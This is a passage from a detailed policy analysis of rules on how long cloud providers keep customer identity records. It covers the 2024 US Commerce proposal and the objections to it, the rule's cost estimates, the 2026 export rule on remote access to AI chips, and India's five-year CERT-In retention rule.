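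Payment history matters more than the name on the account, as Zhou's case shows. He used an alias for the account but paid for six years with cards in his own name. The FBI agent observed that using an alias is common but "it is harder to anonymize financial transactions". Bitcoin made payments harder to trace in the GRU case, but the officers made tracing easier by reusing funds and by receiving hundreds of payment requests at one email account. Investigators could match the exact amounts in those requests to transfers on bitcoin's public ledger.

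The bitcoin ledger is permanent, so transfers remain visible after a provider deletes its file on a customer. But the ledger doesn't show what a payment bought. To connect a transfer to a particular server, investigators need a record from the provider, the payment processor or the attacker.

Judging by the cases, the 2024 proposal covers the right fields. But it is unclear whether it covers records of which customer had which server address. This is a serious gap, because two of the FBI's searches began with those records. The FBI traced the Treasury intruders through the addresses of their servers. It found Zhou's Vultr account because someone had created a Skype account from one of the Vultr account's servers on 17 October 2018. If Vultr had kept Zhou's identity file but deleted its address records for 2018, the FBI might not have known that the file was relevant.

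The cases don't show how useful the proposal's new identity checks would be. The GRU's gibberish addresses should fail almost any check, so attackers would have to buy or forge better identities. Keeping a convincing forged passport for seven years instead of two wouldn't make its information more accurate, but the rest of the customer's file may contain years of payments and log-ins, including a mistake like Zhou's.

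### The cases that never reach court

The public cases are a biased sample. If a provider had deleted the only useful file before the FBI asked for it, prosecutors might never have identified a suspect or filed an indictment. Two years was enough in most of the public cases, but this is weak evidence that it is enough in general.

The bias also makes the fields look more useful than they are. Prosecutors describe the payments and log-ins that led to a suspect, but have no reason to list the files that didn't help identify anyone. An attacker who used fresh bitcoin for every server and never logged in from a familiar address might not appear in any of these documents.

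Providers could supply the missing evidence by reporting, for each subpoena or preservation request about a closed account, how long ago the account had closed and whether they still had the file. A longer retention period would be hard to justify if one request in 100 arrived more than two years after closure, but two years would look too short if one in five did. BIS could also ask the FBI how often an inquiry had ended because a request came too late, and how often the file had survived but contained only false information.

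## Objections to the proposal and what became of it

BIS asked for public comment on cloud customer records in 2021 and again in 2024. It received 21 comments the first time. According to BIS, many commenters supported retaining records across a broad range of services, and commenters generally supported checking every prospective customer's identity. Some predicted that attackers would evade the checks, and most expected a burden on providers.

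The 2024 proposal drew nearly 500 comments (Friedman, *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*). Amazon Web Services raised security concerns about it. Microsoft asked BIS to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*).

Critics mostly objected to collecting identity files at all, not to how long providers would keep them. But BSA, whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, proposed keeping them for at most 90 days, citing federal security guidance that organisations should keep information only as long as necessary. That principle doesn't set a specific period, because how long information is necessary depends on what it is for. Based on the earlier dwell-time figures, a request about a typical espionage intrusion could arrive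 192 days after the account closed, more than three months after the provider had deleted the file under BSA's limit. Neither BSA nor BIS, which had proposed two years, offered evidence for its figure.

### The advisory committee's doubts

Many critics relied on a September 2023 report about foreign attackers' abuse of American infrastructure. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of industry executives who advise the president, submitted it four months before the proposal. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition quotes the report's conclusion that identity checks of the kind Trump's 2021 order described "would be unlikely to decrease" the abuse. NSTAC also expected the checks to cause friction with allies whose help the United States needs against cyberattacks.

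NSTAC had little evidence either way, and acknowledged that nobody had briefed it on any rigorous studies of the trade-offs. The coalition calls NSTAC's conclusion unambiguous, but SIIA, another trade group that opposed the identity checks, says NSTAC found it "at best, unclear" whether the requirements would be useful. The committee's members also came from the industry that would have to pay for the checks.

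NSTAC was also judging a somewhat different plan. Its conclusion refers to collecting and keeping "national identification information", one of the most intrusive fields, which BIS later dropped from the list. That change didn't address the committee's main worry, that attackers would lie.

The committee recommended that the government first develop best practices against abuse, and only then consider identity checks. BIS proposed both together, requiring the checks by default but exempting providers with an approved abuse-deterrence program. SIIA wanted BIS to require best practices instead of identity checks. Investigators would then have had no required retention period to rely on, unless BIS had added one to the deterrence program.

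### Attackers would use false identities

ITIF, the technology policy think tank, argued that BIS should design any checks on the assumption that the people it most wants to find will try hardest to evade them. SIIA added that false identities could point investigators to the wrong people. NSTAC predicted that the trade in stolen identities would grow to meet attackers' demand for accounts that look legitimate. If so, the rule would contribute to more people having their identities stolen.

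The hacking cases only partly support the objection. The attackers had used false names, but investigators found them through payments and log-ins. The objection is therefore a much stronger argument against relying on passport checks than against keeping payment and log-in records.

This points to a cheaper rule than the one BIS proposed. Providers could keep the payment and log-in records they already collect for a fixed time, without asking for passports. CDT (2024), the digital privacy group, asked for something fairly close, "a more limited data set", but it also wanted a shorter retention period. BIS could not go that far by itself because Executive Order 13984 required the Commerce Department to propose identity verification.

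ITIF's complaint about the lack of evidence is harder to answer. ITIF wrote that the government had published little about how attackers use American cloud services or how the proposed rule would stop them, nearly a decade after declaring a national emergency over cyberattacks. BIS conceded in the proposal that it lacked the data to put a value on the rule's benefits.

### Customers would go elsewhere

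Nearly every trade group warned that foreign customers would leave American providers. BSA worried about delay, since a customer who had to wait for an identity check could get a server immediately from a foreign competitor. ITIF expected the checks to be slow, because staff would have to examine documents remotely, in many languages. NetChoice (2024), a trade association for online businesses, predicted that many customers would switch to avoid US oversight.

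The warning is plausible, but these groups gave no estimate of how many customers would leave. A business that has built its systems around one provider would find moving expensive, and might well prefer to send a copy of its company registration. New customers and hobbyists could go elsewhere much more easily. BIS could reduce the loss by letting customers use their accounts during the checks, as BSA asked, though that would also help attackers.

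These customers probably care less about how long a provider keeps their documents than about having to submit them at all. Someone who objects to sending a passport scan to a US provider is unlikely to change their mind if the provider promises to delete it after 90 days instead of two years.

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported identity checks in its comments on the 2021 notice, gave the best general reply. It argued that some effect on US business should not by itself rule out effective checks. It reasoned that providers may offer more anonymity than is good for society because they profit from anonymous accounts while other people bear much of the harm.

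SIIA's point about attackers switching to foreign providers is more troubling. Such a switch would achieve one of the rule's aims, keeping attackers off American servers. But the attacks may still happen, and the foreign companies may be less willing to help American investigators. If many attackers switched because of the rule, investigators could have fewer useful files than they have now.

NetChoice preferred to concentrate on high-risk customers and activity. That makes sense for deciding which customers to check, but it is a poor way to decide which files to keep. Investigators are most likely to need the files for accounts that looked ordinary until months after they closed, and a provider that kept files only on suspicious customers would already have deleted those.

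### The rule would cover too much

The proposal applies where customers can run software that is "not predefined". The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argues that this phrase could cover blog platforms, family photo storage and virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a user's traffic and hide its origin. BIS encouraged this broad reading by listing content delivery networks and proxy services as covered, although their customers normally can't install an operating system or run programs of their choice.

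Some commenters wanted the rule read broadly. According to the coalition, the Motion Picture Association argued in 2022 that it also covered web hosting and domain registration. The International Center for Law & Economics went further and asked the government to consider identity checks for business customers of internet services generally, arguing that anonymous accounts cause problems well beyond rented servers.

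Most of this dispute is about the rule's wording. BSA suggested excluding ready-made software and development platforms by name. The coalition suggested limiting the rule to services that give the customer complete control over the software's content and functions, so choosing a blog template would not count. With either change, the rule would still cover the Ohio company's virtual servers.

The coalition also wanted BIS to exempt services marketed mainly to individuals and small businesses, provided the seller could suspend customers for illegal use. The thief's $40 server would probably be exempt. For other services, the coalition wanted providers to be able to treat a customer as American if the sign-up came from a US internet address. The thief could get one by first renting an American machine. These exemptions would spare many honest customers, but they would also cover the cheap, quick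 accounts that worried BIS.

BIS had already considered excluding small providers but decided against it, reasoning that attackers would then use them. This is a reasonable answer for companies that rent out servers, but not for blog platforms of any size.

### Stored identity documents would attract thieves

BSA shared CDT's worry that the files would become targets, and ITIF was particularly concerned about scanned identity documents. Two breaches in 2025 illustrate the risk. Both happened at companies that had collected documents to check something about their users, though neither is a cloud provider.

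In July 2025, Tea, an app on which women share information about men they date, announced that somebody had got into an old storage system. In October 2025, the messaging service Discord announced that somebody had broken into the systems of a customer service contractor.

| | Discord | Tea |
|---|---|---|
| Documents exposed | Photos of government identity documents | Selfies and photos of identity documents |
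| Why users had sent them | To appeal against decisions about their age | To prove that they were women |
| Why they still existed | Contractor was using them to review appeals | Tea cited law enforcement requirements on cyberbullying |
| How long they had been kept | Apparently not public | At least 17 months, since they came from users who joined before February 2024 |
| Scale | About 70,000 users | About 13,000 images, plus 59,000 other images from the app |

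Tea is the closer comparison. Its privacy policy had promised to delete verification selfies immediately after the check, but it kept thousands of them and cited the needs of police. BIS gave the same justification for its two-year period. Under the cloud proposal, a provider could lawfully still hold a document 17 months after an account closed, with seven months of the retention period left.

Keeping a written description instead of each copy would have prevented most of the harm from the exposed documents. Discord only needed to know whether a user was old enough, and Tea whether a user was a woman. A note such as "identity document checked on 3 March, requirement met" would have recorded the answer without leaving a photograph for a thief to post or reuse. It would not have protected the names, email addresses, IP addresses and last four digits of payment cards that the Discord intruder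 could also have reached.

A cloud provider that kept only descriptions of identity documents would still hold a lot of valuable data, including full card numbers, and investigators would lose the photographs on forged passports. A provider could compromise by recording each document's number and deleting the image. Fraudsters can misuse a passport number, but an image is more useful for passing another company's checks.

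Shortening the retention period would do less than CDT and BSA suggest. Suppose a provider opens a million foreign accounts a year and each lasts three years. It would have 3 million accounts open at any time, and would have to hold those customers' files under any retention period. A two-year period would add 2 million files on former customers, making 5 million in total. BSA's 90 days would add about 250,000, making 3.25 million. The shorter period would cut the number of files a thief could steal by 35 percent, while replacing copies of identity documents with descriptions would remove the scans from all 5 million.

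Former customers would gain the most from a shorter retention period, and they have the best reason to complain, because their files remain at risk after they stop using the service. But a provider with poor security would expose its current customers under any of these periods.

### What Commerce expected it to cost

BIS estimated that the whole proposal would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because BIS didn't know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837. The figures include reading the rule, writing and updating an identification program, certifying it each year, and dealing with foreign resellers and AI training reports. At the high end, updating the written programs would cost $72.8 million, slightly more than the $71.5 million for carrying them out.

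BIS allowed $39 for each new account, based on 0.33 hours of a manager's time at $118 an hour ($38.94). It assumed that each company would open 100 to 1,000 covered accounts a year. The last column below applies the same method to a provider with a million covered accounts.

| | BIS low estimate | BIS high estimate | Provider with a million new foreign accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts a year | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
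| Staff hours | 33 | 330 | 330,000 |
| Annual cost | $3,894 | $38,940 | $38.94 million |

The million-account provider would need about 165 full-time employees, assuming each works 2,000 hours a year. Its bill would be 500 times BIS's low estimate of $77,880 for the entire industry. That estimate is far too low to be credible because it assumes 20 companies with 100 new accounts each, or 2,000 new foreign accounts a year across all the main American cloud providers.

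In practice, a company of that size would automate most of the work. If an outside service charged $2 per check, again an assumed figure, a million checks would cost $2 million, plus whatever the company spent on building the system and handling cases it couldn't resolve. So $39 million may be too high for the checks themselves, but BIS's method doesn't show whether it is.

#### The missing cost of keeping the files

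BIS listed "maintaining a secure recordkeeping system" among the tasks of carrying out a program, but its calculation multiplies only the number of companies, the number of new accounts, staff time and wages. It omits storage, security and the work of answering subpoenas. It also omits existing customers, although according to the preamble providers would collect information from them too.

Storage alone would be cheap. If each of the 5 million files in the earlier example took up 10 megabytes, the provider would need 50 terabytes, which would cost $12,000 a year at two cents per gigabyte per month. Keeping files for five years after closure instead of two would raise the number of files to 8 million and the storage bill to $19,200 a year.

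Security could cost much more. If protecting and managing each file cost $1 a year, the provider would pay $5 million a year under a two-year retention period and $8 million under a five-year one. The $1 figure is illustrative, but BIS needed an estimate like it to compare retention periods.

#### The industry's figures

The trade groups' estimates are much higher. SIIA took a figure of $25 billion for US banks' spending on customer checks in 2019, about 5.2 percent of their revenue, and applied the same percentage to the US cloud infrastructure industry's revenue of $48.6 billion. The result was $2.5 billion a year, nearly 15 times BIS's highest figure. But banks have to look for money laundering and report suspicious payments, and the cloud proposal has no equivalent duty to monitor every customer's transactions. There is also no obvious reason why the cost should be the same share of revenue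 in both industries.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a survey in which banks put the cost of a single customer review at $500 to $4,500. At $500 each, a million reviews would cost $500 million. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells customer-checking software to banks. A bank's review of a company with complicated finances is also a poor guide to the cost of checking someone who rents one server.

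The coalition's more useful figure was one member's estimate that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program. BIS estimated 80 hours of a manager's time, or $9,440, and included nothing for engineers. One company's estimate isn't strong evidence, but sign-up systems that have never handled identity documents would clearly need some engineering.

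BIS also seems to have miscalculated the government's own costs. It assumed that two officials would each spend ten hours on each of 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour. That comes to about $1.02 million, but the proposal gives $409,200.

### The legal objections

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that a court might strike down a final rule. IEEPA, the emergency-powers law that BIS relied on, covers transactions in which foreigners have an interest, but the rule would require providers to question Americans too. The act also bars the president from regulating the exchange of information across borders, and the coalition believes this limit would protect services such as proxies.

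BIS could reply that regulating foreign customers requires first finding out which customers are foreign, and that a rented server is a computing service, not information. The second argument is stronger for virtual servers than for proxies, which mainly pass information along.

The coalition also argues that the rule would be "arbitrary and capricious", the standard under which American courts reject regulations that an agency has not properly reasoned through. The cost estimate and the one-sentence justification for two years could both weaken BIS's defense. A court could find that BIS had failed to explain why two years was the right period without deciding that it was the wrong one. No court seems to have considered any of this, because there has been no final rule to challenge.

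### What happened after the comments closed

The comment period ended on 29 April 2024, and BIS had not issued a final rule when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. That day he revoked Executive Order 14110, Joe Biden's order on artificial intelligence. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his new AI policy.

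The revocation removed the instructions behind the proposal's reports on AI training and its duty to make foreign resellers run identification programs. SIIA and BSA had both asked BIS to handle the two executive orders in separate rules, and the revocation largely separated them.

The two-year retention period rests on Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed in 2021 and which no later order appears to have revoked. BIS listed that order, not Biden's, among the proposal's formal legal authorities. BIS might also be able to keep some of the reseller provisions, because Executive Order 13984 refers to checking foreigners who sublet cloud services. This is an inference from the order's wording, and a provider could argue that Biden's order would have been unnecessary if the earlier one had already authorized those provisions.

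Executive Order 13984 doesn't require BIS to issue a final rule, however. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to "propose" regulations within 180 days, and BIS published its proposal in January 2024.

#### Pending or withdrawn

BIS appears not to have issued a final rule by December 2026, so providers have no duty under the proposal to keep identity files for two years or any other period. It is less certain whether BIS still intends to finish the rule or has formally dropped it. Readers can check its status in the Unified Agenda, the federal government's public list of planned regulations, under identification number RIN 0694-AJ35.

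The agenda sorts entries into five stages, which the Regulatory Information Service Center's *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026) defines. An entry under "Final Rule Stage" would mean that BIS planned to issue a final rule next. "Long-Term Actions" would mean that it expected to take no action for at least 12 months. "Completed Actions" includes both finished and withdrawn rules. Any planned date in an entry would not bind BIS. The proposal could also be missing from the latest edition without having been withdrawn, because agencies need not list rules on military or foreign affairs functions.

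Political conditions have become less favourable to a broad new rule. An order Trump signed on 31 January 2025 requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations to eliminate for each new one they issue. BIS could probably use the order's exception for national security rules here. By November 2026 BIS was regulating remote access to advanced chips through its export controls instead.

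If BIS returned to the 2024 proposal, it would have to respond to the main objections and could change the retention period. A change to 90 days or five years might not require a new proposal, because BIS had asked for comments on the burden of two years and on alternatives. A period longer than five years would be riskier, because companies could argue that they had no warning of it. If BIS kept the two-year period, published a final rule on 4 January 2027 and gave providers the planned year to comply, the file of a customer who closed an account on 4 January 2028 would be among the first that a provider had to keep. The provider would have to keep it until at least 4 January 2030.

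## The 2026 export rule on remote computing and the records it requires

While the 2024 proposal remained unfinished, BIS issued a different rule on rented computing under the export control regulations, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule controls advanced AI chips and how data centers abroad use them. It requires some data centers to find out who owns the companies that rent from them, and they may have to keep the evidence for five years. It doesn't enact the 2024 proposal or give U.S. providers a general duty to identify their foreign customers.

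The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the 2026 export rule on remote computing as an interim final rule, which means it binds companies at once, while BIS accepts comments until 19 January 2027. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

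The rule is a response to Chinese companies that rent chips they can't freely buy. Since 2023 a supplier has needed a license to send advanced AI chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even if the company itself is in another country. But BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the new rule, renting out computing power is still not an export in itself, but a company may need a license for the chips that supply it.

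### When a data center's customers make a license necessary

Under new section 744.24 of the export regulations, a company needs a license to export covered chips, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows the chips are for a data center that will give "significant" computing power to certain customers. Those customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries, including China, are under such an embargo.

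The rule applies according to where the customer is based, and its text covers data centers "wherever located". *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the restrictions as covering data centers in embargoed countries.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the export rules' measure of computing power. A chip's TPP is roughly how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,840, and it takes 758 H100s to pass the threshold.

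The total can include chips at several sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that "linked data centers" count together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each rented 400 H100s to the same Chinese company would together supply about 12.7 million TPP and pass the threshold, though neither would pass it alone.

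It is less clear whether an operator must add up the chips it rents to unrelated Chinese companies. Wiley's summary refers to computing power for "an entity", and Morrison Foerster's to "companies". A cautious operator would add them all, so it would need to identify the parent companies of small customers as well as large ones.

The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. An operator relying on this exception would need to know what its customer was running, but no field in the 2024 proposal's identity file would show that.

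#### What counts as knowing

"Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, as in the 2024 proposal's section on AI training reports. Officials can infer that awareness when a company ignores obvious facts or avoids learning them. An operator therefore can't protect itself by never asking who owns its customers. If it makes proper inquiries and a customer deceives it with forged company records, it may not have had the required knowledge, and its notes on those inquiries would be its main defence.

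#### When the use changes later

A data center might buy chips for local customers, then rent those chips to a Chinese company a year later. Export law treats a change in an item's use within one foreign country as a transfer, even if the item never moves. The data center's owner or operator would need a license before the new use passed the threshold. Morrison Foerster adds that this requirement applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale.

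A company also cannot avoid the rule by putting the chips in a foreign-made server. Section 744.24 has no exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content, although such products are often exempt from other US export controls.

Data centers that were already supplying significant computing power to these customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will decide each application case by case, so an operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if the decision is slow. Johnson reports that the 90 days are for companies with pending chip sales, but BIS gives them to the data centers. Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day concession.

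### What an operator must find out and record

The rule requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign foundries (factories that make chips for other companies) to perform "robust due diligence on their customers". This includes checking whether people in the embargoed countries or Macau have any direct or indirect ownership or control of those customers.

That inquiry is broader than the test for a license. Suppose a company has its headquarters and ultimate parent in Singapore, but a Chinese investor owns 30 percent of it. The operator should find out about the investor, but the stake alone would not require a license. It might justify a closer look at who really controls the company.

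BIS's summary of the rule doesn't list the documents an operator must collect. The license test suggests at least four questions:

- Where are the customer's headquarters and those of its ultimate parent?
- Is the customer passing the computing power to somebody else?
- How much is it using, across all linked sites?
- If the operator relies on the recommender exception, what is the customer running?

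The second question matters because the rule covers "direct or indirect" access. If a Singapore reseller rented 800 H100s from a data center and sublet them all to a company in Shenzhen, it would not be enough for the operator to check the reseller's parent company. It would also have to ask about the reseller's customers. The 2024 proposal would require resellers to run their own identification programs, but the 2026 rule gives the operator its own legal reason to find out who ultimately gets access.

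The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits*, written before the November rule, advises chip exporters to identify a customer's headquarters and parent before shipment, not just the customer's own address. The new rule raises the same questions about customers who rent computing.

The rule also creates a reporting duty for a different set of shipments. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter or other supplier reports the transaction. BIS would learn from the report who received the chips, but not necessarily who rents them.

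A separate January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, comes closer to requiring a customer list. It allows case-by-case licenses for sending Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China and Macau. An applicant must show that the recipient uses rigorous "know your customer" checks to keep out unauthorized remote users. The applicant must also give the bureau a list of remote users who are in, or have an ultimate parent in, any of eight places, including China, Iran and Russia. The government would still have that list after the data center had deleted its own records, but the list would cover only the users the applicant knew about when it applied.

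### The five-year period for export records

BIS's summary of the November rule gives no separate period for keeping the results of due diligence. The general record rules in part 762 of the export regulations therefore seem to apply. They require companies to keep records for five years from the latest of three events:

- the export of the item from the United States;
- any known re-export, transshipment or diversion of it;
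- any other termination of the transaction.

The November rule also amends part 762, so companies should check the current text before relying on these dates.

Part 762 covers contracts, correspondence, notes, financial records and other documents that a company makes or obtains in connection with an export transaction. Like a preservation request, it does not require anyone to create a record. The new rule creates the duty to ask about ownership, and part 762 requires the answers to be kept.

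The record duty applies to anyone "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" who takes part in the transaction, whether on their own account or as an agent. That clearly includes an American chip exporter. A foreign data center operator with no American office could argue that the duty does not apply to it. BIS could reply that the operator deals in chips that US export law controls anywhere, especially if a change of use makes the operator responsible for a transfer. BIS could avoid the argument by making record-keeping a condition of the license, and an American supplier could require it in the sales contract.

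Unlike the 2024 proposal, Part 762 also restricts the destruction of requested records. If BIS or another agency asks for a record, even informally, the company may not destroy it without that agency's written permission, however old it is. This restriction has no 90-day limit, so the agency does not need to renew it.

Five years is half the period for sanctions records, which serve a similar purpose.

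### A Malaysian data center with a Chinese customer

Suppose Tanjung Compute, an invented Malaysian company, runs a data center in Johor. On 1 March 2027 an American supplier ships it 1,000 H100s. The supplier needs a license because Malaysia is one of the five diversion-risk countries and Tanjung has no American parent. At this point neither company expects to have Chinese customers.

On 1 June 2027 Tanjung rents 500 of the chips to a robotics company in Kuala Lumpur. The company is registered in Malaysia and has a Malaysian director, but an extract from the company register shows its parent is in Hangzhou. The 500 chips supply 7.92 million TPP, so Tanjung doesn't need a license under section 744.24 if it has no other customers of this kind. It should still keep the extract and a note of the calculation.

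A year later the robotics company asks for 300 more chips, which would bring its total to 800 chips and 12.67 million TPP. Tanjung must get a license before agreeing, even though it has owned all the chips since 2027 and none of them will leave the building. Suppose BIS grants the license, the expansion happens on 1 June 2028, and the robotics company leaves on 1 December 2033.

The table assumes that part 762 binds Tanjung.

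| Event | Date | Keep related records until at least |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier ships the chips | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2032 |
| Customer rents 500 chips | 1 June 2027 | Apparently no new period, because this rental needs no export license |
| Customer expands to 800 chips | 1 June 2028 | 1 June 2033, if the change of use is a separate transaction |
| Customer leaves | 1 December 2033 | 1 December 2038, if leaving ends the transaction; otherwise no new period |

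Export record periods are tied to the chips, and BIS has long held that renting out computing power is not an export, so the end of a rental probably doesn't start a new five-year period. If it doesn't, Tanjung could delete its evidence about the robotics company on 1 June 2033, six months before the company leaves. That would be unwise, since Tanjung might still have to show that it was complying.

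The 2024 proposal would not require an identity file here, because Tanjung is a foreign company renting out its own servers in Malaysia. If the robotics company instead rented the same 800 chips at the Ohio company's data center in Ohio, the Ohio company would have to keep an identity file under the proposal. It would apparently not need a license under section 744.24, because the chips would never leave the United States. While the proposal remains unfinished, neither rule would require the Ohio company to record who owned its customer.

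### How the two kinds of record compare

| | Export due-diligence record | Identity file under the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To show that a company needed no license or obeyed the one it had | To help investigators find out who rented a server |
| Who keeps it | Chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centers, so far as US jurisdiction reaches them | U.S. providers, and possibly foreign resellers |
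| Customers covered | Companies that might have links to an embargoed country or Macau | All foreign customers |
| Fields | No list in BIS's summary; headquarters, ultimate parent, ownership, amount of computing and sometimes its use (inferred from the license test) | Name, address, payment, email, telephone, log-ins, beneficial owners, checks and discrepancies |
| Trigger date | Latest of the export, a known re-export or diversion, or the end of the transaction | Account closure or last use |
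| Period | Five years | At least two years |

The longer export period would do little to help find the thief in the earlier examples. A person who rents one ordinary server for $40 is far below the threshold and probably isn't using a covered chip. Even a large customer's export record may not contain log-in addresses, which were among the details that identified real attackers. It might contain payment records, but part 762 covers financial documents only if they concern the export transaction.

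An export investigator would first want to know a customer's ultimate parent, and the export record is better than the identity file for showing corporate control. The identity file would list only individuals as beneficial owners. If thousands of small shareholders owned the Hangzhou parent, the file might name its managers without recording that the customer belonged to a Chinese group.

### Early objections

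The comment period is still open, and most of the early commentary is from law firms advising clients. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be important subjects for comment. It also calls some of BIS's statements "contestable", namely those about the legal status of data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access before the rule existed.

Companies have a reasonable case on that point, and could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions as well as more recent guidance. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed the license requirement for chips going to companies with Chinese parents, but told genuine, otherwise compliant data center operators that they need not stop their current operations. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) repeated this assurance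 to clients. Greenberg Traurig called it a limited and temporary reprieve, a fair warning that BIS might withdraw it. Less than six months later BIS gave existing operators 90 days to get a license.

An operator that rented chips to a Chinese subsidiary in 2024 may not have asked about the subsidiary's parent company, because it believed export law did not cover cloud services. If BIS now investigates that rental, the operator may lack the records that would clear it and have no easy way to reconstruct them.

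BIS also skipped the usual round of public comment before the rule took effect. According to Johnson, it relied on its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Operators can still ask for changes, but BIS may not respond before the 90-day period for existing operations ends, 29 days after the comment deadline.

### Bills in Congress

The bill closest to the subject is the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 but which doesn't appear to have become law by December 2026. It would let BIS control a foreign person's remote use of an American item as well as the item's physical movement. The bill doesn't specify which customer details to collect or how long to keep them, but it would give BIS a firmer basis for regulating rentals directly. BIS could then start the retention period when the rental ends, which would remove the uncertainty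 in the Tanjung example.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025 to address smuggling, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location and exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. As introduced, it would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user. The government would hold that record, so a data center's deletion schedule would not affect it. But if "end user" means the company operating the chips, the entry for Tanjung's 1,000 chips would name Tanjung, not the robotics company. This bill doesn't appear to have become law either.

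## India's five-year rule and California's vetoed seven-year bill

Since 2022, India has required cloud providers to keep customer details for at least five years after a customer leaves. This rule is the closest thing to a trial of a retention period longer than the two years in the 2024 US proposal. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill with a seven-year retention period, but the governor vetoed it.

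### The details Indian providers must keep

The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government agency that coordinates responses to cyberattacks, set India's rule in its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act*, issued on 28 April 2022. It explained that service providers sometimes lacked the information it needed to investigate attacks.

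Paragraph (v) requires data centers and providers of virtual private servers, cloud services and VPNs to record seven kinds of information about each customer. The table compares these with the 2024 proposal.

| Required in India | Nearest field in the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|
| Validated name | Full legal name |
| Period of hire, including dates | None |
| IP addresses allotted to the customer or used by it | Addresses from which the customer reaches the account; addresses of rented servers not clearly covered |
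| Email address, plus the IP address and time of registration | Email address, plus the IP address and time of every log-in |
| Purpose of hiring the service | None |
| Validated address and contact numbers | Address and telephone number |
| Ownership pattern | Beneficial owners |
| Not required | Means and source of payment |
| Not required | Documents relied on, checks made and discrepancies resolved |

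India's list largely fills the main gap in the American one, because providers must keep the server addresses they allotted to each customer. However, the directions don't require providers to record the dates of each allotment. If an address passed between two customers whose rental periods overlapped, the required record might not show who had it on the day of an attack.

The more serious omission is payment details, which were the most useful for identifying attackers in the public cases. Paragraph (vi) makes up for a little of this by requiring cryptocurrency exchanges and wallet companies to keep records of identity checks and transactions for five years, but that helps only if the attacker paid through one of them. The customer's stated purpose is unlikely to help much, because an attacker can write "web hosting".

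CERT-In does not explain how a cloud provider should validate a name or address. An annex lists acceptable documents, such as passports and voter cards, but it seems to be meant for the cryptocurrency companies. CERT-In's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022* does explain that, for "ownership pattern", a provider should record whether the customer is an individual, a partnership, a company or something else, with brief details of its key managers. This is much easier than finding everyone who owns 25 percent of a company, but an investor who controls the customer behind the scenes might not appear in the file.

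Unlike the 2024 proposal, paragraph (v) has no exemption based on nationality. If a thief posed as a local dentist, the provider would still have to keep a file on that customer for the full five years.

### When the five years start

India's rule requires providers to keep customers' details for five years "after any cancellation or withdrawal of the registration", or longer if another law requires it. It has no alternative start date based on last use, so it avoids most of the confusion in the American proposal.

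Under India's wording, the Ohio company would have to keep the Lisbon designer's file until 10 December 2032, five years after it closed her account, rather than June or December 2029. If it never closed her account, it could never delete the file. That is bad for the privacy of people who forget about old accounts, but it prevents anyone from reviving a dormant account after the provider has deleted the customer's file.

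CERT-In gave a reason for keeping records but not for keeping them for five years, and none of the 44 answers in the FAQ explains the number. It may have come from India's anti-money-laundering law, which also requires banks to keep identity records for five years after an account closes, but this is a guess. *New CERT-In directions raise grave concerns for data privacy*, an article on the Indian legal news site The Leaflet, objected that it was unclear how five years of retention by VPN companies would improve security.

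### The separate 180-day period for logs

Paragraph (iv) requires companies and government organisations to keep logs of all their computer systems for a rolling period of 180 days. It applies to businesses of every kind, not just cloud providers. In the FAQ, CERT-In lists firewall, web server and VPN logs among its examples, and says companies should record failed events as well as successful ones.

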